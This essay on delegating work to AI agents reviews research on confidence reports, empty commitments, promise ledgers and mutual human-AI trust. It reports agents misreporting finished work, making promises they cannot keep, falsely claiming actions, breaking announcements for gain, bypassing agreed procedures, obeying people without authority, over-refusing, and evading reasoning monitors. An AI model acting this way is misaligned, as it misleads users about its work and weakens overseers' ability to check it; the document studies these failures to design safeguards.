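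The user has to know that such evidence could exist, or she won't draw any conclusion from its absence. The evidence must also be hard to fake. A trial run meets both conditions when the user's software chooses the sample and records the result. Suppose 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones pass a trial. In the right-hand case, 45 easy tasks and 18 hard ones pass out of the 95 with high reports. The trust index rises from 1.1 to 2.5, and a user who would have done every task herself can now delegate the 63 that passed.

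Changing how the agent earns money directly addresses the incentive to misreport. Lovén and Tarkoma show that truthful reporting requires a proper scoring rule and a charge on approval equal to what approval is worth to the agent. The charge offsets the gain from approval, so the agent's payoff depends only on accuracy. When raising the bar for approval is feasible, however, that alone leads to the right decisions, and truthful reports add nothing to the user's payoff.

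A flat subscription also weakens the incentive to overstate confidence, because the provider earns no extra fee when the user delegates one more task. But it doesn't reward accuracy, and a provider that pays for computing power might prefer the agent to decline work. Paying only for success doesn't solve the problem, since a 40% chance of a fee is still better than none. The provider has to lose something when the agent fails. If it earned 1.5 for each success and paid back 3.5 for each failure, it would make 1 on average from a task with a 90% chance of success and lose 1.5 on one with a 40% chance. It would then have no reason to train an agent to bluff, provided the two sides could agree on what counts as failure.

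Changing the incentives will not correct an agent that sincerely overestimates itself. The model in Arghal and colleagues' experiment was already overconfident by nearly ten points when they asked it plainly.

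## Making, keeping and releasing promises

Unlike a confidence report, which is only a prediction, a promise gives the user something to hold the agent to. When Ruth's agent proposed leaving 12,000 customer records until the following week, she also needed it to commit to handling them, and she needed a way to check later whether it had.

### The parts of a promise

Computer scientists worked out what such a promise contains decades ago, for programs that had to depend on one another. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), Munindar Singh treated a commitment as a relation between two parties. Earlier theories had mostly described it as an agent's persistence in its own intentions, which nobody else can inspect. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, build on Singh's account and write a commitment as six parts:

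c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩.

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds. The debtor must act within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends the obligation first. In Ruth's case, the agent must transfer the leftover records for her once her colleague has approved a rule for converting their dates. It has until 6 pm on Friday, unless Ruth cancels the job first.

| Stage | What happens | The leftover records |
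|---|---|---|
| Made | The debtor tells the creditor that it will act | On Sunday the agent promises Ruth the transfer |
| Anchored | The debtor takes a step that will bring the action about | The agent schedules a job that starts when the approval arrives |
| Triggered | The condition comes true, so the debtor must now act | The colleague approves the date rule |
| Fulfilled | The debtor acts within the window | All 12,000 records reach the new server by 6 pm on Friday |
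| Violated | The window closes on a triggered promise with the action undone and no release | Friday evening comes and the records have not moved |
| Released | Someone entitled to do so ends the obligation | Ruth decides to delete the closed accounts instead |

If the colleague never approves a rule, the condition is never met, so the agent has not broken its promise by leaving the records where they are. Someone who judged the agent only by whether the records moved would wrongly conclude that it had.

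Anchoring, which is not one of the six parts, matters for language-model agents because many stop running as soon as they finish a reply.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

An assistant with no scheduler may tell a user "I'll remind you tomorrow," even though it will not run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that neither the agent's tools nor the surrounding software can carry out. Unlike a broken promise, which comes to light only later, an empty commitment is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it, so software can detect it from a single reply and a list of the agent's tools.

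Some empty commitments fail because the agent lacks the necessary tool, as when an agent without email promises to email a summary. Others fail because the agent won't be running at the promised hour, or because they depend on a person whom the agent cannot instruct ("A colleague will call you back"). Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. In a false action claim, the agent reports that it has set a reminder when it has not. In an unanchored promise, the agent promises a reminder and has a tool to set one, but never calls it.

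Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite an assistant to promise to do something later. People ask for reminders, for news when something happens, for a call back, for a later delivery, or for the assistant to remember a fact next time. Each model answered every request in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a document search. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass tickets to human staff. In the main condition, the prompt did not tell the model whether it would run again, which they describe as normal practice.

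With no tools, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies: 37.2% contained an empty promise and 8.7% a false action claim. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because its replies stated plainly that it couldn't do what users asked. The size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-6.1 Sol ran at different settings and judged all the replies, including its own.

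The 45.9% failure rate is probably too high. Human annotators accepted some replies that the automatic checker marked as failures, and if the annotators were always right, the rate could be as low as 31.5%. The rate depends even more on which requests are tested. Tang and colleagues found no usable requests in public chat logs and wrote just over half of the set from templates. Across a general and a customer-service version of the assistant, the models failed on 82% of requests to remember something but on only 26% of requests taken from voice-assistant commands. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged fewer than three empty promises per 1,000 replies, and most of those were false alarms. The benchmark therefore measures how models respond when people ask for follow-up, which people will do more often as assistants take on longer jobs.

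Each added tool mainly removed the failures it addressed. With a scheduler, the four models almost stopped making promises that failed on timing, but they still promised to send emails and remember things. The assistant's role also changed what it promised. When it was a customer-service agent without tools, 27% of its promises were on behalf of colleagues, compared with 1% for a general assistant. A capability statement for such an agent should therefore specify whether it can get a person to call back.

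### Three fixes and the unused scheduler

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a short paragraph of facts about when the model runs and what it can remember. The second was a capability card, a block of text in the prompt listing the tool for each kind of later action, with instructions not to make promises without a matching tool call. The third was to run their checker on each finished reply and have the same model rewrite any reply the checker flagged.

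A remedy that made a model refuse everything would remove every empty promise, so they also counted over-refusals, in which a model declines a request it could have fulfilled. The table gives results for the four open-weight models.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about the runtime | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
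| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Without tools, the assistant cannot fulfill any of the requests, so no refusal is wrong, and the card and the rewriting both work well. With a scheduler, it can fully serve 193 of the 293 requests, and the card becomes much less useful. In one pass through the set, the card prevents about 13 failures but causes about 17 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a failure harms the user at least 1.3 times as much as a needless refusal. That may well be true of a missed medical appointment. Rewriting prevents about 37 failures and adds only one or two refusals. Its score is somewhat inflated, however, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then graded the results, so any failure it missed would count as a success at both steps.

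None of the three remedies made the models call the scheduler more reliably. The paragraph of facts names the scheduler but contains no instruction to use it. The card includes that instruction, but the share of promises made without the necessary call stayed about the same. The models refused more often, which satisfies the card's ban on unsupported promises just as well as calling the tool does. Rewriting happens after the tool calls and changes only the wording, so it can turn "I'll remind you at 9" into an admission that no reminder exists, but it can't set the reminder.

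With a scheduler, Llama 3.1 8B backed 77% of its replies with a tool call and refused almost nothing it could do, while Qwen3.5 9B backed fewer than half and refused 15% of the requests it could have served. Without tools, Llama failed more often than Qwen. A model that promises too freely without tools may therefore be the better choice once it has them, so operators should test models in the setup people will use.

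The checker's rules already identify which tool a promise needs, so the software could hold back a reply when that tool call is missing and ask the model to make it, though Tang and colleagues did not test this. The software should also compare the call with the promise. Their anchoring test checks only that a suitable call is present, so an agent that promised a reminder at 9 am but scheduled it for 9 pm would pass.

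### When keeping a promise has a cost

An agent that sets a reminder in a scheduler has nothing more to do, but most promises about work require it to act later, when it may have a reason to do something else. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games from economics. Each player announces an action and then privately chooses what to do. In one game, five players each hold five tokens and can put them into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among all five. A player who promises to put in five tokens but keeps them gains 3.5, while each of the others loses 1.5.

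The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with individual models ranging from 29% to 68%. Many of these departures hurt nobody. If two players have both announced that they will volunteer for a job that needs one, either can withdraw without harming the other. On average, models departed from their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when their gain would harm it.

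Shi and colleagues assigned the promises themselves, telling each model in the prompt what it had "publicly announced". They tested every possible combination of announcements, including some that would have harmed everyone if kept. For example, when a model had supposedly announced a catch large enough to empty the lake, breaking the promise by taking fewer fish benefited the whole group. The prompt also instructed the model to maximise its payout, and each game lasted one round, so a broken promise had no later consequences.

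The 56.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent will break its word to a user. Ruth can see whether her records have moved, and she can take her next job elsewhere. In the Confidence Game, the prospect of losing later work restrained bluffing, and a one-round game removes that prospect. Shi and colleagues expect models that break assigned announcements to break their own as well. That is possible, but a model that chooses its own announcement can choose one it has reason to keep.

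An announcement did little to bind these models when it conflicted with their instructions, and this narrower conclusion does apply to ordinary work. Suppose Ruth's agent has been told to cut server costs and also promises to keep the old database running for a month. Before accepting that promise, she should check for conflicting instructions and change them, or take the decision away from the agent.

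Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the models, more than half of the explanations showed little sign that the model had noticed it was breaking its announcement. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it. Either way, a monitor that searched an agent's reasoning for mentions of lying or breaking promises would miss most of these cases.

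### Promises about how to work

Users often care about the method as well as the result, as when an auditor wants an agent to open every file instead of searching for keywords. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether agents follow such procedures after agreeing to them. Under the default wording, none of six models did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its trials and then bypassed it every time. With only ten trials, a true compliance rate as high as about 25% could produce that result.

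The models could follow a procedure. They complied 97% of the time when the task was to leave an audit trail, a kind of task in which, according to Shin, a written rationale earns reward. They complied at most 4% of the time when the task was to read files or mask private data, where a rationale earns none. When Shin removed the tools that let an agent delegate the work, compliance rose from 0% to 75%. Shin concludes that the gap comes from the agent's environment rather than the trained model, although training presumably affects which shortcuts the model takes. If a user cares about the method, removing the tool that makes the shortcut possible seems more useful than asking the agent to agree to the procedure again.

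The *Model Spec* requires an agent to work within an agreed scope. Agreeing to one is a promise of this sort, since the agent undertakes to stay within certain limits whatever the task. A user can check a promise to move records by looking at the server, but can rarely tell from the result whether an agent stayed within its limits, because it can exceed them and still finish the job perfectly. Checking that requires a complete log of what the agent did. Withholding permissions, as Ruth's hosting company did, is safer where it is possible.

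### Claims that the work is finished

A broken promise does less damage if the agent admits it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to read all at once. The researchers then compared each report with the record of tool calls, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

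Even on that generous test, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review in its final report, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59%, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 96%.

The false claims often concealed real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents improved coverage, but in each of the six models tested this way, at least 83% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

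These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But long, tedious work is also what people most want to hand over and least want to check. A completion message should therefore take its list of files from the software's log. Ruth's agent did something similar when it sent a comparison of the two databases that her colleague could rerun.

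Asking an agent beforehand how firmly it is committed to a rule does very little to help predict whether it will follow it. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three open-weight models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then tested the models on scenarios in 12 regulated fields. Most of the scenarios included pressure to break a rule. A separate model rated the stated commitment as strong or absolute in every one of 5,760 runs. In their standard configuration, the models complied in 94% to 97% of runs, but they made the same strong statements before the violations, so the statements did not help predict which runs would include one. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question, such as one about the policy for a particular case, might be more informative.

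The researchers mainly wanted to know what happens when an operator replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's instructions and memories. In two of the three pairings, compliance changed by about three percentage points, more than it varied between repeated runs of the same model. These differences are small, and one is barely distinguishable from zero. They still matter for promises that run for weeks, because the model that has to keep such a promise may not be the one that made it. An operator who swaps the model should retest how the agent behaves, because asking it to reaffirm its promises would produce the same reassuring answer as before.

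### Who may cancel a promise

Suppose that on Tuesday Ruth's colleague tells the agent not to bother with the closed accounts. The agent's promise depends on his approval of the date rule, but the agent made the promise to Ruth. His message ends the promise only if he has standing, the entitlement to release a party from a particular promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) give standing to the creditor (here, Ruth), to anyone the creditor has named to decide about that promise, and to anyone the operator's policy authorises. The creditor's manager has no standing by default, because rank alone doesn't confer it. Some companies would want a different rule for managers, and Wei and colleagues accept that there is no single right answer without a written policy.

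Six models were tested as a shared assistant in a scripted company chat. In one script, Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple once an agenda is final, and it agrees. Someone then cancels the request, other conversation follows, and the agenda is finalized. An assistant can err by carrying out a promise that Alice has cancelled, or by dropping one because someone without the authority to cancel it said to. The table shows how often each error happened when the assistant had no policy about who may cancel.

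| Model | Acted after the creditor cancelled | Dropped the promise, without asking, after a message from someone without standing | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The last column shows how often each model dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, as a baseline for forgetting. Llama dropped these about as often as cancelled ones, so its 61% is weak evidence of obedience. GPT-6.1 Sol's baseline comes entirely from one task, in which the prompt left out the text of an announcement and the model's reply was a reasonable request for it.

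Smaller models tended to lose track of the cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge that it should not book the room, then book it a few messages later when the agenda became final. The larger models kept track of the conversation but obeyed whoever had spoken. After a colleague's direct cancellation, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When the colleague only hinted at a cancellation or reported it second-hand, GPT-6.1 Sol usually asked Alice first. Turning on written reasoning made two of the smaller models behave more like the larger ones: they acted on fewer cancelled promises but, without a policy, dropped more because of what someone without standing to cancel them had said.

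Colleagues could also revive a promise that Alice had cancelled. When a colleague told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

### Why the rule and the record both matter

Wei and colleagues first tried adding a written policy to the prompt, under which only the requester or someone the requester had named could cancel a promise, and the assistant had to check with the requester about any other cancellation. The two larger models then largely stopped dropping promises on a colleague's word. The policy barely helped Qwen3.5-9B with promises that Alice or her delegate had cancelled, and GPT-6 Luna carried out 49% of these cancelled promises, up from 21%. The policy only covers who may cancel, so it does little for a model that has lost track of whether anyone has cancelled.

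Showing the assistant an accurate record of each promise and its creditor made matters worse for some models. Gemma carried out 74% of released promises with the record, up from 53% without it, because the record still listed the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding a line that showed whether someone with standing had released the promise cut the figure to 32%.

In the final experiment, the assistant kept its own ledger. It could add a promise, name the person it was owed to, and mark the promise as open, on hold, done or released, and it saw the ledger again after every message. Without a policy, four of the five models tested almost never carried out a released promise. But when someone with no right to release a promise tried to do so, these models recorded the release in 42% to 85% of cases and then acted on it.

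The next table shows strict accuracy. An assistant counted as correct only if it handled the promise properly and told the requester whenever it acted on a delegate's cancellation or on a true claim that the task was impossible.

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Ledger and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
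| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |

Each model did best with both, although only GPT-6 Luna's improvement over the policy alone was clearly larger than chance would explain. Wei and colleagues left GPT-6.1 Sol out of this experiment because it did not carry out released promises, and it had already reached 81% with the policy alone. The scripts were simpler than office life. Only the requester answered questions, and the researchers wrote the first ledger entry for the assistant. An assistant that had to notice its own promises before recording them would probably do worse.

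### What to put in the message and the ledger

The failures in these studies suggest what a promise message should contain. Here it is for Ruth's leftover records.

| Field | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Promise 7 | A cancellation ends the wrong job |
| Debtor | The migration agent, with its model version | Nobody retests the agent after a change of model |
| Creditor | Ruth | The agent doesn't know whom to ask about a doubtful cancellation |
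| Action and test | Move 12,000 records; the two databases must match | The agent reports a partial job as complete |
| Condition | Written approval of the date rule by Ruth's colleague | The agent starts too early or waits for a signal that never comes |
| Time window | By 6 pm on Friday | There is no point at which the promise counts as broken |
| Limits on method | No changes to other records; the agent has no permission to make any | The limits depend on the agent's word |
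| Anchor | Scheduled job 311, with the scheduler's receipt | The promise may be empty |
| Who may release it | Ruth only | Anyone's "don't bother" ends it |

These entries should stay fixed unless Ruth and the agent agree to change them. The shared ledger keeps them and records what has happened to the promise. Its entries for that week might read as follows.

| Time | Status | Cause | Evidence |
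|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 5 pm | Open | The agent makes the promise | Receipt for job 311 |
| Tuesday, 11 am | On hold | The colleague says nobody needs the records; he has no standing | His message, and the agent's question to Ruth |
| Tuesday, 2 pm | Open | Ruth wants to keep the records | Her reply |
| Wednesday, 9 am | Triggered | The colleague approves the date rule | The signed rule |
| Wednesday, 10:30 am | Fulfilled | Job 311 finishes | Matching counts from both databases |

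The "on hold" status lets the agent pause without treating the promise as cancelled. The cause column lets Ruth see if a promise was wrongly released and correct it before Friday. The colleague's promise to review the date rule belongs in the same ledger, because the agent can't start without that review.

The agent should not be the only one able to write in the ledger. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the smaller models recorded wrongful releases even when given the policy, Qwen3.5-9B in 46% of cases and Llama in 68%. Software can prevent most of these by accepting the status "released" only from the account of someone with standing to release the promise. It can also fill in receipts and counts from its own logs. Interpreting a hint such as "looks like we won't need those after all" still takes a model, and the safe response is to ask Ruth.

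Anchoring also makes a release harder to carry out. Once job 311 is in the scheduler, it will run whether or not the agent remembers that Ruth has cancelled it. The ledger therefore has to link each promise to its scheduled job, and the software has to delete the job when someone with standing releases the promise.

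## What people signal to the AI

Ruth's agent could not transfer the leftover records until her colleague had approved the date rule. Agents rely on people too, and what an agent should do next often depends on facts that only a person can supply.

| What the AI needs to know | Example | Decision it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and limits | The shop must open by 7 am on Monday, and the old database must stay | Proceed within the limits, decline steps outside them, and ask if a goal and a limit conflict |
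| Authority to approve | Ruth's colleague may approve the date rule but not the deletion of the old database | Proceed on his approval, or ask Ruth |
| Ability to check | He can compare two databases but can't read the migration code | Explain more, or give him a test he can run |
| Time set aside for checking | He has 30 minutes on Sunday evening | Proceed in one go, or ask to split the work into pieces that fit |
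| Promise in return | He will test card payments before the shop opens | Proceed with the switch, or decline it if nobody will test |

Checking changes the delegation threshold. Suppose a failure destroys something worth L unless the person catches it first. She catches a share v of failures, and checking takes effort worth k. Delegating then pays when

p > 1 − (e − c − k) / [r + (1 − v)L].

With the earlier values (r = 10, e = 4, c = 1 and L = 20), the threshold is 90% if nobody checks. A check that takes 1 unit of effort lowers it to 83% if it catches nine failures in ten. If it catches only half, the threshold stays at 90% and the person gains nothing from checking. An agent with an 85% chance of success should therefore go ahead for someone who catches nine failures in ten and hold back for someone who catches half.

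### An agent's estimate of its partner

Researchers call an agent's estimate of how far it can rely on a person artificial trust. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, define trust in either direction as a belief:

T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x)).

TW_y(x) is how trustworthy y is towards x, and B_x is what x believes about it. The definition names both parties because y may treat different partners differently, as when a driver follows one navigation system and ignores another. Between an agent a and a human h, trust is mutual and appropriate when both beliefs are correct:

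T(a, h) = TW_h(a) and T(h, a) = TW_a(h).

In their example, a person drives a car on an agent's instructions, and the agent takes over when there is danger. To know when to take over, the agent has to predict whether the driver will follow an instruction, which depends partly on whether she trusts the agent. So the agent also needs a belief about how trustworthy she believes it is, written B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))).

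Centeio Jorge and colleagues model the agent's estimate of a driver's trustworthiness as a weighted sum of her ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the agent) and integrity. Evidence of ability could come from how she brakes and keeps her distance, and evidence of willingness from how often she ignores instructions. The researchers don't set the weights or test the model. They measure integrity by how closely the driver's priorities match the agent's, which would give a low score to an honest driver with different priorities.

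The nested belief also carries a risk. An agent that knows a person trusts it too little can become more reliable, or it can change only how the person perceives it, which the 2021 paper allows. The second option is another form of the reassuring message, aimed at someone whose doubts the agent has modelled.

Goodwill is hard to observe, so *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) looks for behaviour that hints at a person's trustworthiness. Accurate, thorough work suggests ability, helping with a teammate's task suggests benevolence, and keeping one's word suggests integrity. In an experiment with 54 people in a simulated supermarket, such cues seemed to influence trustworthiness, but the players' strategies and how they weighed benefits against drawbacks mattered more. For example, someone with plenty of goodwill may not come to help because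 the walk is too long.

In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) turn observations of a person's behavior in a search-and-rescue game into trust scores. For each kind of task, the agent keeps one score for whether the person can do it and another for whether they will. Both start at zero and change by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 after an observation. Lying about the location of a critically injured victim, for example, lowers both by 0.4. The willingness score also accounts for people's preference for easier tasks. The agent adds the two scores and relies on the person if the total and its confidence in the estimate are both high enough.

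Adding the scores hides whether a person lacks ability or willingness. A person who scores 0.4 for "can" and −0.2 for "will" gets the same total as a person with those scores swapped, but the first needs a reason to help and the second needs instructions. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) describes a closely related threshold test, in which estimates of capability, predictability and integrity must reach a required level before a mission goes ahead. A protocol should set a separate minimum for each quality the task requires.

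The agent in the rescue game also told people how much it trusted them. Among 120 participants, explaining its trust estimate raised satisfaction and trust in the agent, but displaying the estimate as a graphic did not. People's higher trust may or may not have been better calibrated. A better reason to show people the estimate is that they can correct it.

People may need to signal to an AI agent because it can mistake their reaction to its failures for a fault in them. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people moved boxes with a virtual robot over two games, and for half of them the robot began failing in the second. The failures made people less trustworthy towards the robot, and they also trusted and liked it less. Some of this was probably reasonable, since a player who stops sharing heavy boxes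 with an unreliable robot has correctly adjusted her reliance on it. An agent would be wrong to interpret that adjustment as ill will.

Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork. Centeio Jorge recommends it in the dissertation *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* and reports that people want artificial teammates to consider their preferences only when the work isn't critical. How much an agent can learn by asking depends on how well people describe themselves.

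### What people say about their own involvement

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same 30-minute task with the same coding agent while thinking aloud. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that, as the instructions pointed out, did not record who had left. Unless directed otherwise, the agent made up a "left the company" label from some of the columns and then predicted it from the same columns, so the resulting accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 people who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this error, and none of them noticed it.

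Participants who left the building of the model to the agent produced 68% of the required work on average, compared with 27% for those who steered the agent by hand. Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Validity scores averaged 52% for the 13 people who delegated and 62% for the six who steered, and the researchers did not test the difference. The link between involvement and understanding was much stronger. The more involved people stayed, the better they could explain what they had made (a rank correlation of 0.73).

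Before starting, participants rated on a five-point scale how involved they usually stay when working with an agent. The researchers then rated how involved each person actually was. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than they showed and none had claimed less, with an average gap of about one point. Three of the eight experts had claimed more and five less. One designer, who had described his work as human-led, sent the agent two prompts in the whole session. He pasted in the instructions, then asked whether the result met the requirements. His notebook was complete, but he couldn't explain how the model worked.

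The ratings described people's usual work, and this task was unfamiliar to many of them, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was dishonest. But an agent that asked "Will you review this?" would face the same problem, because people would answer based on their habits even when the task didn't fit those habits. Even after doing the task, only four of the 20 people revised their rating.

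Self-reported expertise was more informative. People classified as experts from their own answers about data-science skills scored 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the experts with low scores had left most decisions to the agent. Only a person's conduct shows whether they are using their expertise to check the work.

Even a promise to read everything is weak evidence that someone will catch errors. One participant said while reading, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues", and carried on. In a separate exercise without AI, none of the 20 participants noticed that a passage described a negative correlation although the reported figures were close to zero.

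An agent could instead ask about the decision that matters most, for example where the "left the company" label came from. If the person can't answer, the agent should explain more before building on that decision. Ma and colleagues also recommend smaller steps and compulsory check-ins. These take time, and in the study the people who understood their work best had completed 30% of it, compared with 76% for the rest. The study had only 20 people and one task, so Ma and colleagues present all of this as a source of hypotheses.

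### What people say they will do

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined statements that people had a reason to make falsely, using records of 42 students playing a repeated game against five AI agents with different personalities. In each round, the student and the agent could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. Both earned 2 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 3 points and left the other with nothing, so a player could gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting. In the rounds analysed, 96% of the decisions students announced were to cooperate, and they defected after 28% of those announcements.

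Eight open-weight language models, which had not played, then predicted each choice. The table covers rounds in which the student had stated a decision.

| | Accuracy from earlier choices in the game | Accuracy with the round's conversation added |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds with a statement | 73% | 74% |
| Student kept the statement | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke the statement | 65% | 17% |

Reading the conversation barely changed the models' overall accuracy, because they mostly treated what the students said as true. This made them more accurate when students kept their word but less accurate when students broke it, which is the case that matters most to an agent deciding whether to rely on a promise.

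Ignoring statements would also be a mistake. When students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models gave this a 13% chance when they saw only past choices, and 69% when they also saw the conversation. When the prompt listed what the student had said and then done in each earlier round, the average prediction fell to 40%, matching the actual rate. Including earlier conversations without the outcomes lowered it only to 60%.

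This strongly supports recording people's promises in the same ledger as the agent's. Suppose Ruth's colleague says he will check a migration that has an 85% chance of success, and that he catches nine failures in ten when he does check. If the agent takes him at his word, the threshold for proceeding is 83%, so it should proceed. If the ledger shows that he has carried out only six in ten of the checks he promised, the threshold is 87.5%, and the agent should first ask for a firmer arrangement, which it can do without accusing him of anything.

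Each pairing of person and agent should have its own record, because a person who ignores one agent's requests may answer another's promptly. Students cooperated with the agreeable agent in 71% of rounds and with the extraverted one in 55%, but the models predicted almost the same rate for both.

The 40% figure comes from 53 rounds with 20 students in a low-stakes game that rewarded betrayal. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had also turned off the models' written reasoning. Ruth's colleague gains nothing by deceiving her agent, so he probably keeps his word more often than the students did. But the novices in Ma and colleagues' study also had no motive to deceive, and they still described themselves too generously.

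### Statements that software can check

People can rely less on trust when software can verify a statement. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies this to purchases that agents make for people. Its central message, the mandate, is a digitally signed record of the buyer's instructions. In the version Google announced, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The seller and the payment company can then check the signature, as a program does with a signed agent card.

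In the scripted office chats described earlier, assistants often obeyed whichever colleague had spoken last. A signature would let software reject the message "Ruth says go ahead" unless it came from Ruth, but it can't show that she read the terms or that the purchase suits her purpose. An agent needs different checks for the other things it has to know about a person.

| Statement | How software could check it | What remains unknown | Cost to the person |
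|---|---|---|---|
| "Spend up to $300" | A signed limit, or a cap on the account | Whether the limit suits her goal | Setting it up; a seller who sees the limit may price up to it |
| "I can approve this" | A signature compared with a list of approvers | Whether she read what she approved | Keeping a key safe; a lasting record of her approvals |
| "I know how to check this" | A sample containing a planted error | Whether she would catch other kinds of error | Time spent on a test; a record of her mistakes |
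| "I'll spend an hour on it" | A log of the files she opened | Whether she paid attention | Monitoring of how she works |
| "I'll test payments on Sunday" | The result recorded by the payment system | Whether the test covered the right cases | Giving the agent access to payment logs |

The privacy risk increases through the middle rows of the table. A record of which files an employee opened and which planted errors she missed would be as useful to her manager as to her agent. The software could reduce this risk by reporting to the agent only whether a review took place and deleting the details after the job.

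The other limit is effort, since more human oversight means more work for the user, as one of the propositions Centeio Jorge attaches to the dissertation states. OpenAI's warning against making users confirm every trivial step also applies to signatures, so signatures are best kept for actions that are expensive or permanent. For other actions, an unverified statement and a record of how earlier statements turned out are usually enough.

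### A developer's promises to its model

Developers also make statements to their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants its Claude models to have, and includes commitments to them. Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning instead of only giving orders, try to develop ways for Claude to register disagreement, tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation, and seek its feedback on major decisions that affect it. It aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. It also commits to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

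These commitments differ in how binding they are. Keeping the weights is a specific action that either happens or doesn't, but promises to "try", "aim" or "seek" are so vague that almost nothing Anthropic did would break them. Claude or anyone else could check a more specific commitment, such as a promise that Anthropic will publish each retired model's stated preferences, and Anthropic's response to them, by a certain date.

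Checking these promises is harder for a model than for a person. It can't visit the storage site, and it usually carries no memory from one conversation to the next. Anthropic could publish a digital fingerprint of each set of weights and have an outside auditor confirm every year that a stored copy still matches. A model with web access could read the auditor's signed statement. But whoever runs a test can control the web pages, the signature software and the date the model sees, so the model can trust even a perfect signature only as much as it trusts the channel that delivers it. A developer could also train the model to believe the assurance. Outsiders who can inspect the company are therefore better placed than the model to hold it to its promises.

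Testers may be tempted to give a model false assurances that a test is real, because they want to learn how it behaves when the stakes seem real. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to weigh this against testing Claude in artificial scenarios. It also says that it hopes to find ways for Claude to trust Anthropic when it counts.

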